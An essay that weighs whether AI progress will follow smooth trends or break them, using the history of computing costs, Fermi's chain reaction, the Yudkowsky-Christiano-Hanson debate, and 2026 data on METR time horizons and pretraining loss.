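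Another difficulty is that AI capability has no natural unit. An addition is the same operation in 1950 and 1960, so we can say that one computer does twice as many as another. But as *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues, a benchmark score may show that one AI model is better than another without showing how many times better. You could stretch one part of the scale and squeeze another, which would keep the models in the same order but turn a straight line into a curve. Whether a trend in AI capability "held" can therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of scale.

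### The break in the 1940s

Nordhaus's series contains a clear counterexample to the claim that trends usually survive such changes. Before relays and tubes arrived in the 1940s, the cost of computation fell by about 0.6 percent a year. Afterwards it fell by about 36 percent a year (a logarithmic rate of 45 percent). Someone extending the pre-war trend in 1945 would have expected the cost to fall by about 6 percent over the next ten years, but it fell by a factor of about 90.

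This was a change in slope more than a jump, because most of the savings came over the following decade. But many people care about gradualism because they want to know whether they can extend today's trends, and a change in slope can make a forecast as wrong as a jump can.

The series also covers the later switches to transistors, which had no clear effect on the trend, and to chips, after which costs fell more slowly. Three cases are too few to show what is typical, but they don't suggest that new hardware usually leaves the trend unchanged. Surveys of other technologies have also found jumps often enough that it isn't safe to assume a trend will be unbroken.

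A gradualist might reply that the two cases differ in how much people were investing. Before the war, no government had paid for a calculating machine like ENIAC. By 1955, computers were an industry, and the US government was funding several rival switching devices. The two cases fit the idea that trends break mainly in neglected fields, though imperfectly, because companies were already competing to sell calculators before 1940. But the gradualist would now be claiming that trends are steady in crowded fields, and the evidence for that has to come from many industries, of which computing is only one.

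### Smooth measures and sudden effects

Even if some measure of AI improves smoothly, the effects of AI may be sudden. Astral Codex Ten describes a hypothetical AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 in one year leads to a paper in a third-tier journal, while its rise from 66 to 200 in a later year transforms society. Both increases look the same on a logarithmic graph.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, gives a real example from physics. In December 1942, the physicist Enrico Fermi ran the first self-sustaining nuclear reaction in a pile of uranium and graphite bricks. The key number was $k$, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces by splitting atoms. While $k$ is below 1, each stray neutron starts a chain that dies out after a total of

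$$1 + k + k^2 + \cdots = \frac{1}{1-k}$$

neutrons. Raising $k$ from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the total from 100 to 1,000, and the pile settles at the higher level. Once $k$ reaches 1, the sum is infinite and the pile no longer settles. A small, smooth change in the arrangement of the pile thus produces a completely different kind of behaviour.

Fermi's pile reached a neutron multiplication factor $k$ of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons came out after a delay. If $k$ had been 1.0006 without the delayed neutrons, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi understood this and shut the pile down after 28 minutes. Someone who had only watched the neutron graph and expected it to behave as before could have caused a disaster. Yudkowsky adds that the example isn't an argument that AI resembles uranium.

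The transistor also had effects that the cost of computation doesn't capture, such as the pocket radio.

Christiano accepts that effects could in principle be sudden if people built the first version of something only after it would be a very big deal, but he thinks they usually build it somewhat before. He and Yudkowsky disagreed about OpenAI's code-writing model Codex. Yudkowsky thought it had suddenly appeared at a surprisingly high level. Christiano agreed that it was a radically better demonstration than earlier systems, but said it still wasn't useful and would improve gradually. Christiano seems to have been closer to the truth, because the length of software tasks that AI models could complete grew at a fairly steady exponential rate for several years afterwards.

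### Hanson and Christiano on why AI should be gradual

The economist Robin Hanson argued for gradual AI progress before Christiano did. The work by Yudkowsky, Hanson and Sotala includes a debate on the subject from late 2008. According to Astral Codex Ten, Hanson expected AI progress to resemble the Industrial Revolution, with many people inventing and improving many technologies over decades, and no single moment when everything changed.

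Yudkowsky's 2013 paper gives an argument for this position that he attributes roughly to Hanson, though Hanson had not confirmed it. Any one AI would be small compared with a world economy of over seven billion people, so for some time AI progress would depend mostly on contributions from the rest of the economy and little on how well an AI could improve itself.

Christiano's case is more about money and effort. Large improvements are easier to make in areas where nobody has spent much. His example is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a leading professional at the board game Go in 2016. He estimates that AlphaGo jumped ahead by a few years of progress, and says that such jumps happen when a large laboratory takes over from individual programmers. He expected companies to invest trillions of dollars in AI eventually, which would leave few easy gains for one project to find. Astral Codex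 Ten reports that he still gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

Yudkowsky draws the opposite lesson from AlphaGo, which added only a little to existing AI techniques yet broke the trend in Go. Having most of the technology doesn't guarantee even a modest share of the effect. He points out that no cryptocurrency with 95 percent of Bitcoin's ideas and 10 percent of its transactions appeared a year before Bitcoin.

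Part of this disagreement is about what kind of system AI is. A computer's price is the sum of its parts' prices, so making one part much cheaper can save no more than that part's share. This limited how much transistors could lower the price. Other systems don't work at all until every part is in place, so adding the last part takes them from useless to working. That is roughly how Yudkowsky sees the Wright brothers, who built the first aeroplane that could fly rather than a larger version of an earlier one. Existing AI systems are already useful, unlike an aeroplane that can't leave the ground, but they could still lack something that would make them far more capable.

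### Base rates and the details of the case

Yudkowsky's colleague Rob Bensinger doubts that the history of other technologies should count for much. In the discussion between Christiano and colleagues, he says that the impact of a prototype, whether an aircraft, a bomb or an AI, depends on how it works and not on human ideas of impact. Someone in 1800 who learned that new physics would make city-destroying bombs possible should not have estimated their power from the history of boats and buildings. He also compares using broad base rates to standing in a bookshop and worrying that it may not have your book because most shops don't sell books.

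Rohin Shah defends using base rates. If new discoveries in many fields rarely have large immediate effects, there is probably some reason, even if nobody knows what it is, and that reason may apply to the next field. Shah would start with a chance of around 5 percent that a discovery has such an effect, and raise it on learning something like "entirely new physics". He saw no such detail in the case of AI.

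The transistor doesn't settle this dispute. It worked on different physics from the tube and still caused no sudden large change in the cost of computing, so new physics alone is not enough to cause one. But Bensinger's approach also gives the right answer. An engineer who looked at the details in 1954 would have seen that a transistor cost far more than a tube and gave no clear gain in speed, and so would not have expected it to make computers suddenly cheaper.

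Bensinger is right that good knowledge of a case should outweigh a base rate, but such knowledge is scarce for AI. Fermi could calculate that his pile would become self-sustaining between the 56th and 57th layers. Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that nobody understood the possible designs for intelligent systems well enough to predict that precisely. As long as that is true, base rates deserve some weight, though the transistor is only one case among many.

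### If the researchers speed up

Yudkowsky's sharpest objection to trend lines began as a question to Kurzweil. *Response to Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), a critical blog post, quotes Yudkowsky's account of it. Kurzweil's graph showed a $1,000 computer matching the human brain, then exceeding it a thousandfold, then a billionfold, all on the same historical trend. Yudkowsky asked why the arrival of such machines didn't change the trend.

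Astral Codex Ten quotes a thought experiment in which the minds designing computers run a million times as fast as human ones. They do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, and in 20.9 hours they experience as much time as passed between the birth of Socrates and the death of Turing. Would they still take a year and a half to produce the next generation of hardware?

The answer depends on how much of the work is thinking. If thinking takes up a share $s$ of the old doubling time $T_0$ and becomes $k$ times faster, the new doubling time is

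$$T = T_0\left(1 - s + \frac{s}{k}\right).$$

With $T_0$ at 18 months and $k$ at a million, the doubling time would fall to 47 seconds if the work were all thinking. (Astral Codex Ten's figure is ten times too large.) The doubling time would be 1.8 months if thinking were 90 percent of the work, and nine months if it were 50 percent. Building factories and running experiments would soon limit the pace, as Astral Codex Ten also notes. Still, the old trend would continue only if $s$, the share of the work that is thinking, were close to zero, which is unlikely.

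The inference from hardware to AI has a serious weakness. In both 1955 and 1965, human engineers designed computers, and they thought at human speed. Research effort in the chip industry later grew many times over, but individual researchers didn't start thinking a thousand times faster. The switch to transistors therefore gives no evidence about a technology that speeds up its own designers.

Christiano replies that before there is AI that is great at improving itself, there will be AI that is mediocre at it. He imagines AI making the whole field of AI research twice as fast, then twice as fast again after perhaps six months, then again after three. If the intervals kept halving, they would add up to

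$$6 + 3 + 1.5 + \cdots = 12 \text{ months}.$$

Progress on this path has no jumps, at least until it reaches physical limits, but a trend line drawn before the path began would be useless within a year. Yudkowsky accepts that mediocre systems will come before great ones, but he thinks the gap between them could be a month or even an hour.

A mild version of the thought experiment may already be under way. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, examines how far AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, a leading AI company. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR concluded that the speed-up might be about twofold. METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of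 this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore can't check the estimate properly.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the feedback loop into three steps. Better AI provides more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. A twofold speed-up without a shortage of computing power is evidence against the view that such a shortage would stop the loop almost at once. Shortages could still slow it later, so Davidson considers runaway growth more likely than before but far from inevitable.

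### What happened to AI's trend lines

AI also provides a more recent test of straight-line forecasting. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. For years the time horizon doubled about every seven months. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, says in The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) that the organisation had not expected "such a straight line".

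METR published the measure in March 2025, so it could not have chosen it to fit later results. The trend then steepened, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. *METR Time Horizons* had predicted that in 2026 or 2027 growth would fall back from tenfold a year to a slower pace. Doubling every 3.6 months is still tenfold a year, so the slowdown had not begun by November 2026.

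*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a forecast that relied on the older trend. In January 2026, the best model had a time horizon of about five hours, and the trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra guessed 24 hours to allow for a faster recent pace. Within weeks, a new model reached about 12 hours, and Cotra decided the forecast was much too low.

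That may have been premature. METR's estimate for the new model was very uncertain, with a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. By November, the best public models had reached 27 hours, close to Cotra's guess, but on a newer and harder set of tasks. Horizons from the two sets evidently aren't comparable, because going from 12 to 27 hours in nine months would mean doubling every 7.7 months, which is the old pace and contradicts METR's own estimate.

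METR's estimate of the doubling time is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, while the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

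An even larger break appears in pretraining loss. Pretraining is the stage at which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it does so:

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the $i$th piece of text. Perplexity is $e^{\text{loss}}$, so loss and log-perplexity are the same thing. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's record and proposed the measure as a shared standard for AI developers. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a bent line to the 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. In terms of perplexity, the yearly fall went from 2 percent to 14 percent.

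The break may come partly from a backlog. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research and surplus computing power within a few months. A backlog could explain most of the recent fall in loss if OpenAI made no progress during those two years, which is an extreme assumption. Loss fell by roughly 0.07 between late 2022 and February 2026. If all of that came before the two-year standstill, the normal pace was nearly 0.06 a year and the backlog was about 0.11, close to the 0.12 that nine months at the new pace would produce. But if OpenAI had kept up half the normal pace during those two years, the backlog would be only about 0.03 and would leave much of the recent fall unexplained. IBM's late switch from the 709 to the 7090 is a similar case.

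Measures of the same AI models also disagree, as computing per dollar and per kilowatt-hour did for transistors. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for good answers. Pretraining loss doesn't depend on that stage, as *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains.

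In 2026 the disagreement went the other way. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss broke its trend while two broad capability indices, ECI and MCI, stayed on theirs. METR tentatively attributes the gap to differences in how well models use additional output, the text they generate while working on a problem.

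The ECI had already broken its trend in 2024. In a November 2026 entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist (2024) points out that the ECI's rate of increase roughly doubled around the time OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems at length. Progress in Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor in late 2025. Nostalgebraist suspects this happened because Anthropic was later to use this kind of training on a large scale, not because AI was assisting with research. If so, a new training method sped up progress first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic.

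Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* supports the view that the method mattered. Progress sped up on three of its four measures, and reasoning models show both a one-time jump and a trend two to three times as steep. Those three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning is easier because a computer can check the answers. The fourth showed no acceleration, though it has too little early data to rule one out. Kinniment and colleagues also tested tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

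Reasoning models seem to have changed the trend in AI, which someone relying on the transistor case would not have expected a new method to do in such a crowded and well-funded field. This is evidence against simply extending old trends. It is weaker evidence against Christiano's view, because he expects AI research to accelerate and only denies that it will jump suddenly.

### How fast gradual progress can be

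The change in METR's time horizons is small by AI Impacts' measure of discontinuity. A year at the new pace brings as much progress as 23 months at the old one, so models gain only 11 months on the old trend each year. To count as even a moderate discontinuity, a model would have to be ten years ahead of the old trend in a single jump. With a seven-month doubling time, that is an increase of $2^{120/7}$, or about 145,000-fold. In March 2025, when the time horizon was about an hour, a model would have had to complete tasks that take a person about 70 working years.

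Gradualists have never claimed that progress must be slow. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson writes that economic output came to double about every 15 years after the Industrial Revolution, roughly 60 times as fast as in the previous seven millennia. Another change of that size would reduce the doubling time to three months. Yudkowsky says Hanson has predicted doubling times between a month and a year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to replace human researchers would bring a century of technological progress in a decade.

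Progress at today's pace could have dramatic results even without a jump. If the time horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months from 27 hours, it would reach 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, in 22 months.
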